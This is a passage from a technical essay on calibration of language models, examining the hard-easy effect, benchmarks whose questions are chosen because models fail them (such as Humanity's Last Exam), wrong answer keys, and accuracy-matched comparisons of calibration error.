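Linear dependency is a particular danger in evaluations of language models because the model's own results are the most convenient measure of difficulty. In the extreme case, an evaluator labels the questions the model got right as easy and the ones it got wrong as hard. A perfectly calibrated model that always gives 80% confidence will then be 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 80 points overconfident on the hard ones.

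Ranking topics by accuracy is a milder version of the same mistake. If this model is equally good at 40 topics and answers 25 questions on each, chance alone will give its per-topic accuracy a standard deviation of 8 points. The 20 lowest-scoring topics will average about 74% and the other 20 about 86%, so the model will look about 6 points overconfident on the "hard" topics and underconfident by the same amount on the "easy" ones.

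Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had already warned in 1980 that defining difficulty by participants' own answers inflates the effect, including in their 1977 study, which is why they used the ratio of the two numbers. An evaluator can also rank the questions by how other people or models did on them. If only the model's own results are available, the evaluator can use half the questions on each topic to determine its difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. In the example with 40 topics, average overconfidence would then be zero for both the hard and the easy topics, apart from noise.

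### Why calibrated judges show the effect

Using separate data removes the linear dependency, but even a perfectly calibrated judge can still show a hard-easy effect. The judge in the example with random errors could become calibrated by saying 0.825 instead of 0.9 and 0.675 instead of 0.6. Its average confidence would then be about 0.79 on the questions with a real chance of 0.9 and 0.71 on those with a real chance of 0.6. Recalibration would therefore increase the hard-easy effect, raising both the underconfidence on easy questions and the overconfidence on hard ones from 7.5 points to about 11.

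For any calibrated judge, $C$ is the average of $Q$ among the items with that confidence, so the variance of $Q$ equals the variance of $C$ plus the grouping loss. It follows that

$$\text{cov}(Q,\; C - Q) = \text{var}(C) - \text{var}(Q) = -\,\text{grouping loss}$$

The left-hand side is negative when overconfidence is higher on harder items. A calibrated judge therefore shows this effect whenever there is grouping loss, meaning that stated confidence differs from the true probability of success on more than a negligible share of items.

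Merkle (2009), in *The Disutility of the Hard-Easy Effect in Choice Confidence*, derived the general condition for sets of questions. Let $d$ be the accuracy on a set and $f$ the mean confidence. The covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is

$$\text{cov}(d,\, f - d) = \text{sd}(d)\,\bigl[\text{sd}(f)\,\text{corr}(d,f) - \text{sd}(d)\bigr]$$

The hard-easy effect appears exactly when the expression in brackets is negative. This is always the case if mean confidence varies less between sets than accuracy does. It is also the case if confidence is unrelated to the questions, so a participant who gives random confidence ratings will show the effect.

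To see how easily realistic judges meet the condition, Merkle assumed that each stated confidence is the true probability $t$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that all the tests draw their questions from the same pool. Confidence then varies less than accuracy if

$$\sigma^2 < \mathbb{E}\,[t(1-t)]$$

If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the right-hand side is 0.167. Published estimates of the error variance for people range from 0.015 to 0.03, so the condition holds by a wide margin. Merkle tried many other distributions and found that the effect disappeared only on tests where judges were almost certain about every question.

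A judge with no error also meets the condition and would have a slope of −0.89 across tests from the evenly spread pool, steeper than the −0.72 in the selected samples that Juslin and colleagues reviewed. The slope is steep because tests from the same pool differ in accuracy mainly by luck, which is another instance of linear dependency. It would be closer to zero if the tests differed in real difficulty and the judge's confidence tracked that difficulty.

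Merkle concluded that the presence of the effect cannot distinguish good judges from bad ones or support one theory of confidence over another. That conclusion concerns the direction of the slope, but the size of the slope can still be informative if difficulty varies for a known reason and accuracy has no sampling error.

### Eleven language models and a life table

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) created a test that meets both requirements. Their preregistered study gave 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. Across all the sets, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

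On the standard sets, overconfidence depended strongly on which questions the models found hard. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models in percent, with overconfidence in percentage points.

| Question set | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o overconfidence | o3 accuracy | o3 overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic problems (LSAT-AR) | 36.1 | +49.5 | 96.5 | −15.0 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85.3 | +8.0 | 86.1 | −3.5 |
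| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 93.1 | −13.7 | 97.7 | −22.1 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 96.9 | −4.9 | 98.1 | −15.4 |

The logic problems were hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3, and only GPT-4o was overconfident on them. A mix of 22% logic problems and 78% reading questions would bring GPT-4o's overconfidence to about zero. But the two sets also differ in subject and format. GPT-4o was more underconfident on the reading questions than on the science questions, even though the science questions were easier for it, so difficulty can't be the only cause.

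The new test, LifeEval, varies difficulty while the task stays the same. A question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability for a guess $k$ and a radius $r$ comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration:

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

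Here $S_i$ is the probability that someone of that sex who has reached the given age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability of dying at age $i$ after reaching it. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve, so it does not depend on the model's answers. Michael and colleagues originally planned to count each guess as right or wrong, but they used the exact probability instead, which leaves no chance error in accuracy and hence no linear dependency.

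The hard-easy effect was still large. With a radius of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a radius of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. By Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's ratio, confidence changed 56% as much as it should have. Little of the error on the hardest questions arises because confidence can't go below zero. If the models' confidence had random errors as large as those Juslin and colleagues estimated for people, cutting it off at zero would raise an average of 9.6% by only about 2 points, but the models' average confidence was about 25 points too high.

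The five models sold as reasoning models did much better than the six chat models:

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups made almost equally good guesses, so the difference between them is almost entirely in their confidence. The best possible guesses would have had a 56.8% chance of being right. A slope of 0.732 means that the chat models' confidence changed only about a quarter as much as it should have. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. But the two groups overlap. The chat model Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slope of 0.192, lower than the 0.327 of the reasoning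 model Claude Sonnet 4.

Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables from their training data. Michael and colleagues had a language model check the written explanations for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's. Among the answers without such evidence, the average slopes were 0.197 and 0.728, nearly the same as before. But at most 45 answers remained for each of those three models, and o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412 on its remaining 36. The evidence that reasoning models do better even when they haven't memorized the tables therefore comes mainly from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose slopes were 0.177 and 0.264.

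### Fault or noise

Michael and colleagues explain the effect much as Erev and colleagues did, by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy that responds too little to difficulty. The LifeEval results support this description, but the chat models' miscalibration is still a fault. Every question states the radius, and a guess that must be right to within one year is less likely to succeed than one that can be off by twenty. A model that ignores the radius is failing to use information it has. The reasoning models had much smaller slopes with guesses of nearly the same quality, which also shows that a large effect is avoidable on this task.

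On most benchmarks, the hard-easy effect is weaker evidence of a fault in the model. A question can be hard because the model has learned something false, and then the question contains no cue that the model should lower its confidence. Overconfidence on a set of such questions shows a gap in the model's knowledge, and even a model that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary questions would be overconfident on them. To call the hard-easy effect a fault, an evaluator would have to show that the model could have recognized the hard questions as hard.

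LifeEval does not test that ability very well, because its difficulty comes from the uncertainty of human lifespans and not from gaps in the model's knowledge or skill. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, comes closer. The models rated how difficult each task was, and the study compared these ratings with how often they solved it. They could pick out the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success.

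## Questions selected because models fail them

Even a calibrated model can look overconfident if an evaluator chooses questions based on whether the model got them right. In the extreme case from the previous section, a model that always states 80% confidence looks 80 points overconfident on the questions it got wrong.

Benchmark developers often discard the questions that current models can answer, then test the same models or newer ones on the rest.

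The size of the effect depends on whether a model's failures repeat. Take the items with stated confidence $c$, and let $Q$ be the probability of success on each. If the model is calibrated, $Q$ averages $c$. A filter that keeps the items the model fails once keeps each with probability $1-Q$. If the model states the same confidence on a second attempt, its accuracy on the surviving items is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-Q]} = c - \frac{\text{var}(Q)}{1-c}$$

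The last term is the apparent overconfidence, and var($Q$) is the grouping loss from the previous section. If every item has a success probability of 0.8, the failures were due to chance and the model stays calibrated. If the model always gets the same 80% of the items right and always fails the rest, var($Q$) is 0.16 and the overconfidence is 0.80. For the earlier model with success rates of 0.95 and 0.65, the overconfidence is 0.0225/0.2 ≈ 0.11.

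The filter also affects models that were not used to select the questions. If model A fails a share $1-a$ of the items and a calibrated model B is tested on those items, B's overconfidence is $\text{cov}(Q_A, Q_B)/(1-a)$. This is positive whenever, among questions to which B gives the same confidence, the two models tend to fail the same ones.

### Random cities and tricky quizzes

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that much of the overconfidence people showed in earlier psychology experiments came from the choice of questions. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on cues. For example, someone asked which of two West German cities is larger might pick the one with a team in the top soccer league. When only one of the cities had a team, it was the larger one 91% of the time, so a person who uses this cue and states 91% confidence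 is calibrated on random pairs of cities. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north, and usually reliable cues often fail on those.

To test this, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They stated a confidence between 50% and 100% for every answer.

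| | General knowledge (selected) | Cities (representative) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Mean confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Overconfidence | +13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers given with 100% confidence | 72.4% | 90.8% |

Accuracy was 19 points lower on the selected questions, but confidence was only 4 points lower.

The two sets also differ in subject, so Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that were as hard for the students as the 50 general-knowledge questions. On these, the students were about as overconfident as they had been on general knowledge. This is selection on the outcome, since the students' answers and confidence ratings were unchanged and only the selection of questions differed. Luck probably played only a small part, because 80 people had answered each question. The result shows that selection can produce an effect of this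 size, but not that the writers of the general-knowledge questions selected them this way.

The students also estimated how many of each 50 answers they had got right. On the selected questions, their estimates were only about one answer too low on average, although their stated confidence in each answer implied about seven more right answers than they gave. On the city questions, their estimates were about nine too low. They seem to have expected a typically tricky quiz when estimating their totals, but not when judging single answers. Warning them about overconfidence or offering a prize for the best performance did not reduce it.

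In a second experiment with 97 new participants, overconfidence was 14 to 16 points on the selected questions and 2 to 4 points on the randomly sampled cities. The higher city figure, 3.7, is three standard errors above zero, so random sampling removed most of the overconfidence but perhaps not all. Juslin and colleagues later found a similar contrast in their review of 130 sets of questions.

Language models also rely on cues that question writers can exploit. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions with popular but wrong options. When the models chose a very popular option, their mean confidence was 0.52 and their accuracy was 0.03. The low accuracy largely results from the test's design, but lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors, since about 29% of them were on questions that the same model answered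 correctly when the wrong options were less popular than the right one.

### The filter in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions in over a hundred subjects, competing for prizes of up to $5,000. Each question first had to pass an automatic check:

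1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried to answer it. If it had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview tried too.
2. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right, since one might guess correctly.
3. Human experts reviewed the questions that passed.

The developers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed the check. For most attempts, then, at least one model could answer the question. Contributors could also adapt their questions to the models. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change details such as the number of options.

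Phan and colleagues then tested eight models on the final questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini answered only those without images.

| Model | Part of the filter | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | 89 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 82 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | 83 |
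| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4 | 80 |

The filter models got a few questions right on the second attempt because their answers vary from one run to the next. Grok 2 wasn't part of the filter but scored lower than three of the four filter models in the table. Either the models fail many of the same questions, or the questions would have been very hard for Grok 2 even without the filter.

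Phan and colleagues interpret the high errors as a sign of hallucination, since the models gave wrong answers confidently instead of recognizing their uncertainty. This is partly right, because the questions are visibly specialized and a model could learn to state low confidence on questions of that kind. But the filter had already pushed accuracy close to zero, and when accuracy is zero in every bin, RMS calibration error is the root mean square of the stated confidences. The table therefore shows mainly that the models stated high confidence. It can't show whether the same confidence would have been too high across all the questions that contributors submitted, because that would also require the models' confidence and accuracy on the rejected questions.

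*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects to the interpretation itself. Because of the loophole described earlier, a model that always hallucinates can have a calibration error of zero, while a model that always answers correctly but with 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

### How HLE computes its calibration error

The prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, extracts the confidence and compares the answer with the answer key. If a response contains no confidence, o3-mini records 100%, which raises the error whenever the answer is wrong.

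HLE takes its code for RMS calibration error from *PixMix* (2021), a paper on image classifiers that uses bins adapted to the data. The code puts 100 predictions in each bin by default, as do *AugMix* and the related *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), so 2,500 answers are split into 25 bins of equal mass. Chance adds $p(1-p)/100$ to the squared error of a perfectly calibrated model, so such a model would score at most 5% on average. The errors in the table are far too large to be due to chance.

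### Scale AI's look at o3

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines why these two models got much lower calibration errors than earlier models. It compares each model with a random baseline, which keeps the model's answers but replaces each confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. The table gives differences in percentage points and all other figures as percentages.

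| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported RMS error | Reported random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34.7 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 58.9 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4 | 96 | 82.6 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85.0 | 83 | 45 |

Three of the models did much worse than random numbers, because their confidence was much higher than the 50% that random numbers average. o3 did about as well as random numbers. Its confidences were spread almost evenly over the scale, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between them and accuracy. They point out that on such a hard test, a model can lower its calibration error just by stating lower confidence.

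The merging inequality implies that RMS calibration error can't be lower than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The error for o3 is within rounding of this limit, but the other three are 2 to 3 points below it, which is more than rounding can explain.

The random baselines are also too low. If confidence is uniformly random and accuracy is $a$, the RMS error with unlimited data is

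$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + (0.5 - a)^2}$$

This gives 41% for o3 and 51% for o1, compared with the reported 36% and 45%.

The formula in *AugMix* includes every bin, so it can't produce a value below the limit. Code that left some answers out of the sum could produce one, as could calculating the means and errors from different sets of answers. For example, leaving out one bin of 100 would lower o1's error from 85% to about 83%, but it would not bring o3's random baseline down to 36%. The published figures aren't enough to identify the cause.

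There is another reason to doubt o3's error. The squared RMS error equals the squared average gap plus the variance of the gaps across bins. If o3's confidences were spread evenly and unrelated to accuracy, that variance would raise its error to around 45%. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little, including o3's 2-point lead over random. The difference between o3 and o1 is much too large for these problems to explain.

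### The ranking reverses on easy questions

Han and colleagues also ran the models on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems that all of them nearly always solve. The last column shows the drop in mean confidence from GSM8K to HLE divided by the drop in accuracy, the ratio Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used for people.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K confidence (%) | GSM8K error (%) | HLE error (%) | Confidence drop / accuracy drop |
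|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 | 34 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 96.9 | 99 | 3 | 57 | 0.28 |
| o3-mini | 96.2 | 100 | 4 | 80 | 0.05 |
| o1 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 | 83 | 0.08 |

o3 had the lowest error on HLE and by far the highest on GSM8K, where it was underconfident. o1 was the other way around, because it stated nearly full confidence on both tests. Neither test alone shows how well a model adjusts its confidence to the question. The ratio suggests that o3 adjusts it most, although still by much less than it should. The two tests also differ in subject and style, so the ratio may partly reflect how strange the HLE questions look.

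The result for o3 also depended on the prompt. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer, o3's mean confidence on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, while its accuracy hardly changed. Under the new prompt, o3 no longer reported confidences of 50% or below, even though it still didn't give the requested explanation.

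### Wrong answer keys pass the filter

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of these passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. On such questions, a model that is right and confident counts as confidently wrong.

HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later removed errors that outsiders reported and had experts audit samples of the questions. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set.

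Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *HLE-Verified* and checked all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They then compared models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The "revised questions" in the table are those whose wording or answer key changed, not those where only the explanation was corrected.

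| Model | RMS error, full set (%) | RMS error, revised questions (%) | Accuracy, revised questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 → 36 | 63 → 28 | 14.4 → 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 → 32 | 59 → 27 | 20.0 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 → 49 | 74 → 45 | 19.0 → 48.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 73 → 63 | 83 → 47 | 8.3 → 43.1 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 10 points on the full text-only set and by 38 points on the revised questions. If its accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up about a quarter of the set. The other models' gains imply similar shares.

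Most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy, but confidence changed too. The models' mean confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on questions whose faulty wording was repaired. Correcting an answer key only changes which answers count as right, whereas rewording gives the model a different question. The drop in error therefore comes partly from better grading and partly from a change in the models' behaviour.

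The corrected scores may also be somewhat too favourable. Zhai and colleagues used language models to check answers and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. If the experts tended to accept answers that several models agreed on, the new keys would bias scores in the models' favour, the opposite of the original filter's effect.

Grading can distort conclusions about confidence even when questions aren't selected because models fail them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) used exact matches with a reference answer to choose between ways of setting confidence for two models on three question sets. On 141 held-out answers, the chosen methods scored better than the models' own stated confidence under exact matching, but worse when people judged the same answers. The difference was smaller in a repeat with 255 new questions.

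### Similar accuracy, different errors

Models with similar accuracy on HLE can have very different calibration errors, although most early models had both low accuracy and high calibration error. On the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page in late November 2026, one model had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%, while another had an accuracy of 46.4% and an error of 51%. Among models with accuracies of 19% to 22%, errors ranged from 34% to 72%. The model with the highest accuracy, 54.8%, had an error of 39%.

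A model with 46.4% accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of about 54%, so the model with an error of 51% is close to the worst that overconfidence can produce. The model with an error of 20% can have a mean confidence of at most about 67%, or slightly more if the code still gives values that are too low. Since both models answered the same questions about equally well, the difference in error must come mainly from their stated confidence. Selection may still have raised both errors above what they would be on unfiltered expert questions.

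The effect of the original filter should weaken as new models fail different questions from the ones GPT-4o and o1 failed. But the developers also maintain a separate, regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. On September 17, 2026, they released an edition with corrections from the past year and with some easy questions replaced by harder ones from a private set. If they judged ease by what current models could answer, they again selected questions based on whether models answered them correctly.

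Suppose a new edition of a benchmark replaces 10% of the questions, and a model's accuracy is 90% on the questions removed and 20% on those added. Its overall accuracy would fall by 7 points, and if it stated the same confidence on both sets, its overconfidence would rise by 7 points. Correcting wrong answer keys would raise accuracy and lower overconfidence. A model's calibration error could therefore rise or fall between editions even if the model stayed the same.

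## Comparing models that differ in accuracy

The two models with about 46% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam are easy to compare because they were right equally often. Most comparisons are between a stronger and a weaker model, and then accuracy itself affects the score. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and is right on a share $a$ of them. All the answers fall into one bin, so

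$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|$$

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

If two models always state a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10 and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. The second model does better on both measures only because it answers more questions correctly. As accuracy rises, ECE improves only until accuracy reaches the stated confidence, while the Brier score keeps improving as long as the stated confidence is above 0.5. A model that always states 0.9 and is always right has an ECE of 0.10 but a Brier score of 0.01.

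The confidence doesn't have to be constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider two models with the same spread of confidence on their right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and the same spread on their wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. If both models are overconfident in every bin,

$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

With mean confidences of 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, ten more points of accuracy lower ECE by nine points.

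This improvement is real for anyone who takes the stated confidence at face value, since 0.9 is closer to the truth for a model that is right 80% of the time than for one that is right 60%. But the lower ECE does not show that the stronger model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, though people often read it that way.

### Yang and colleagues' accuracy-controlled evaluation

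Yang and colleagues tested eight pairs of open models to find out how often accuracy determines the result of such comparisons. Three pairs differ in size: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The other five each compare one model at two levels of reasoning: three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, and both sizes of GPT-OSS at high and low effort.

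Two of the five datasets test factual knowledge: FreshQA (600 questions) and TriviaQA (1,500). The others test reasoning: GPQA Diamond (198), part of LiveBench (200), and the computer science, chemistry and physics questions of MMLU-Pro (2,841). Yang and colleagues obtained confidence in three ways:

- They showed the model its own answer and asked for a number from 0 to 100.
- They asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". This method is known as P(True).
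- They had the model answer each question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the first one (self-consistency).

Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the difference in accuracy correlated with the difference in ECE at −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). Models with a larger lead in accuracy tended to have a larger apparent lead in calibration. The interval is probably too narrow, because the same models appear in many of the 40 combinations.

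They then compared each pair again under three matching schemes.

Distribution alignment reweights the answers of the more accurate model until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. If model A has accuracy $a_A$ and model B has a lower accuracy $a_B$, each right answer from model A gets the weight $a_B/a_A$ and each wrong answer gets $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$. Yang and colleagues recommend this method as the default because it uses every answer.

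Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the models have equal accuracy on the remaining questions. It kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.

Candidate alignment pools the two models' answers to each question and has both models rate every answer in the pool. The share of correct answers is then the same for both models.

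Yang and colleagues call it a ranking reversal when the model with the lower error on the full data has the higher error after matching. The table shows how often the ECE ranking reversed, in percent.

| Source of confidence | Type of question | Distribution alignment | Instance alignment | Candidate alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Knowledge | 43.8 | 50.0 | 18.8 |
| Stated number | Reasoning | 58.3 | 62.5 | 33.3 |
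| P(True) | Knowledge | 37.5 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| P(True) | Reasoning | 54.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Self-consistency | Knowledge | 6.2 | 18.8 | 56.2 |
| Self-consistency | Reasoning | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

Reversal rates reached 53% in some settings for model pairs that differ in size, and 65% for pairs that differ in reasoning. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than ten points, but gaps larger than that made no clear further difference. Rankings were most stable on MMLU-Pro, where half of the comparisons had no reversal under any scheme.

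At least one of the three schemes reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of the 120 combinations of pair, dataset and confidence method. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, especially on the two datasets with about 200 questions. The ranking clearly reversed under at least one scheme in 31 combinations, about a quarter of the total, where the bootstrap intervals before and after matching both excluded zero, with opposite signs.

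On MMLU-Pro, thinking raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model from 70.9% to 85.6%, and the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 25.1 to 12.6 percentage points. If all of this error was overconfidence, mean confidence was 96% without thinking and 98% with it, so ECE halved because more of the model's answers were right. After distribution alignment, ECE was 25.1 points without thinking and 26.1 with it, so the drop in the original ECE is not evidence that thinking improved the model's self-knowledge.

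Yang and colleagues tested only open models, and they did not check whether the matched rankings predict anything useful, such as how well a model decides when to abstain. Their main experiments count answers as right or wrong. In a smaller test with partial credit for programming and instruction-following tasks, the larger Qwen2.5 model again had a lower ECE than the smaller one before matching and a higher ECE after both distribution and instance alignment.

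### Two calibrated models

The following objection is based on arithmetic, not a published finding. Suppose model A always states 0.9 confidence and is right 90% of the time, while model B always states 0.6 confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so they should tie in a fair comparison of calibration.

Distribution alignment gives each of A's right answers a weight of 2/3 and each wrong answer a weight of 4. A's weighted accuracy is then 60%, its confidence is still 0.9, and its error is 0.30. B keeps its original weights and has an error of 0, so it ranks as better calibrated. If we instead reweight B's answers to match A's accuracy, the ranking reverses, because B now has the error of 0.30.

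| ECE | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, no matching | 0 | 0 |
| A reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.30 | 0 |
| B reweighted to 90% accuracy | 0 | 0.30 |
| Only questions with the same outcome | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The last row shows instance alignment, assuming the models' errors are independent. Both models are right on 54% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so accuracy on those 58% is 93%, which is close to A's confidence and far from B's. Two of Yang and colleagues' schemes therefore rank the two models in opposite orders, although the models are equally well calibrated.

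This happens because calibration compares a stated confidence with the share of right answers at that confidence, and weighting answers by whether they were right changes that share. This has the same effect as changing the base rate of an event. By the odds formula from the section on base rates, A's odds of 9 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, so the correct confidence on the reweighted data is 0.6. A could get a perfect reweighted score by stating 0.6, but it would then be 30 points underconfident on its actual answers. Any model that is calibrated at its own accuracy gets a positive error when its answers are reweighted to a different accuracy, unless it only ever states 0 or 1.

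*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes a related problem: judging forecasts only on the cases where an extreme event occurred can discredit even the most skilful forecasters. It concludes that grouping cases by outcome is problematic but grouping them by forecast is not. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that people who group cases by outcome may wrongly accuse calibrated forecasters, and it recommends averaging the outcomes for each predicted value, as a reliability diagram does.

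Yang and colleagues justify the weights by analogy with causal inference, where researchers reweight two groups of patients to match on a characteristic, such as age, that affects both which treatment patients receive and how they respond. In the analogy, the model is the treatment and correctness corresponds to age. But correctness is a consequence of which model answered, whereas a patient's age is set before treatment. Adjusting for correctness therefore removes part of the difference between the models as well as the distortion it is meant to remove.

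The method also assumes that if a model's accuracy fell, the spread of confidence among its right answers would stay the same, and so would the spread among its wrong answers. This holds for a model that states 0.9 on every question, but not for one that recognizes harder questions and becomes less confident on them, which is the ability the comparison is meant to detect. To find out which kind of model A is, one would have to test it on questions that it actually gets right 60% of the time.

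The same thing happens with real models. On MMLU-Pro with self-consistency, the larger Llama 3.1 model had 57.6% accuracy and an ECE of 5.0 points, while the smaller one had 31.6% accuracy and an ECE of 6.8 points. Both errors are fairly small. Distribution alignment raised the larger model's error to 15.8 points, well above the smaller model's. Yang and colleagues count this as a reversal, just as they count a case where a model was nearly certain of everything, but it is weak evidence that the larger model only seemed well calibrated.

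### What each scheme measures

Distribution alignment estimates what the calibration error would be if the model's right and wrong answers came in different proportions but its confidence on each kind stayed the same. This is a good way to find out whether a lower ECE comes from the mix of outcomes, as it did for Qwen3, but it does not show which model's confidence is closer to its real success rate.

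Instance alignment shows which model's confidence was closer to the outcome on questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The questions both got wrong are the most useful, because they show which model is more confident in shared mistakes. But even when both models are calibrated, the more accurate one will look worse on these questions and better on those both got right, so one has to read the two sets together.

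A model can still be perfectly calibrated on the pool under candidate alignment, because the method doesn't select or weight answers by whether they were right. But it measures how well a model grades answers, including another model's, and a model that grades well may still be badly calibrated about its own answers. The method can also show whether a model favors its own answers.

Yang and colleagues present the schemes as a supplement to ordinary scores and advise reading all three together. They say their results don't make ECE or the Brier score uninformative. Used that way, the schemes are a sound way to check claims that larger or reasoning models have better self-knowledge. The counterexample is a reason not to treat a matched score as the true calibration ranking.

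### Safetywashing and the Brier score

An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict the correlation of −0.67. It examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. If they don't, a developer can present a gain in capability as progress on safety, hence the title. The study correlated accuracy with two calibration scores, counting lower error as better, for chat models on MMLU and image classifiers on ImageNet.

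| Correlation with accuracy | Language models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

The Brier score correlated strongly with accuracy, while RMS calibration error barely did. For language models without chat training, the correlations were 98.6% and 2.5%. Ren and colleagues explained the difference by splitting the Brier score into a calibration term and a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, and they recommended RMS calibration error for comparing models. For example, the two calibrated models above both have an RMS error of 0, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24.

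This advice doesn't remove the problem that Yang and colleagues found. When confidence is constant, RMS calibration error is also $|a-q|$, so it improves with accuracy just as ECE does. How much accuracy affects the error depends on whether more accurate models are also more confident. If they are, the gap between confidence and accuracy can stay the same, but if every model is nearly certain of every answer, the gap is roughly the share of wrong answers.

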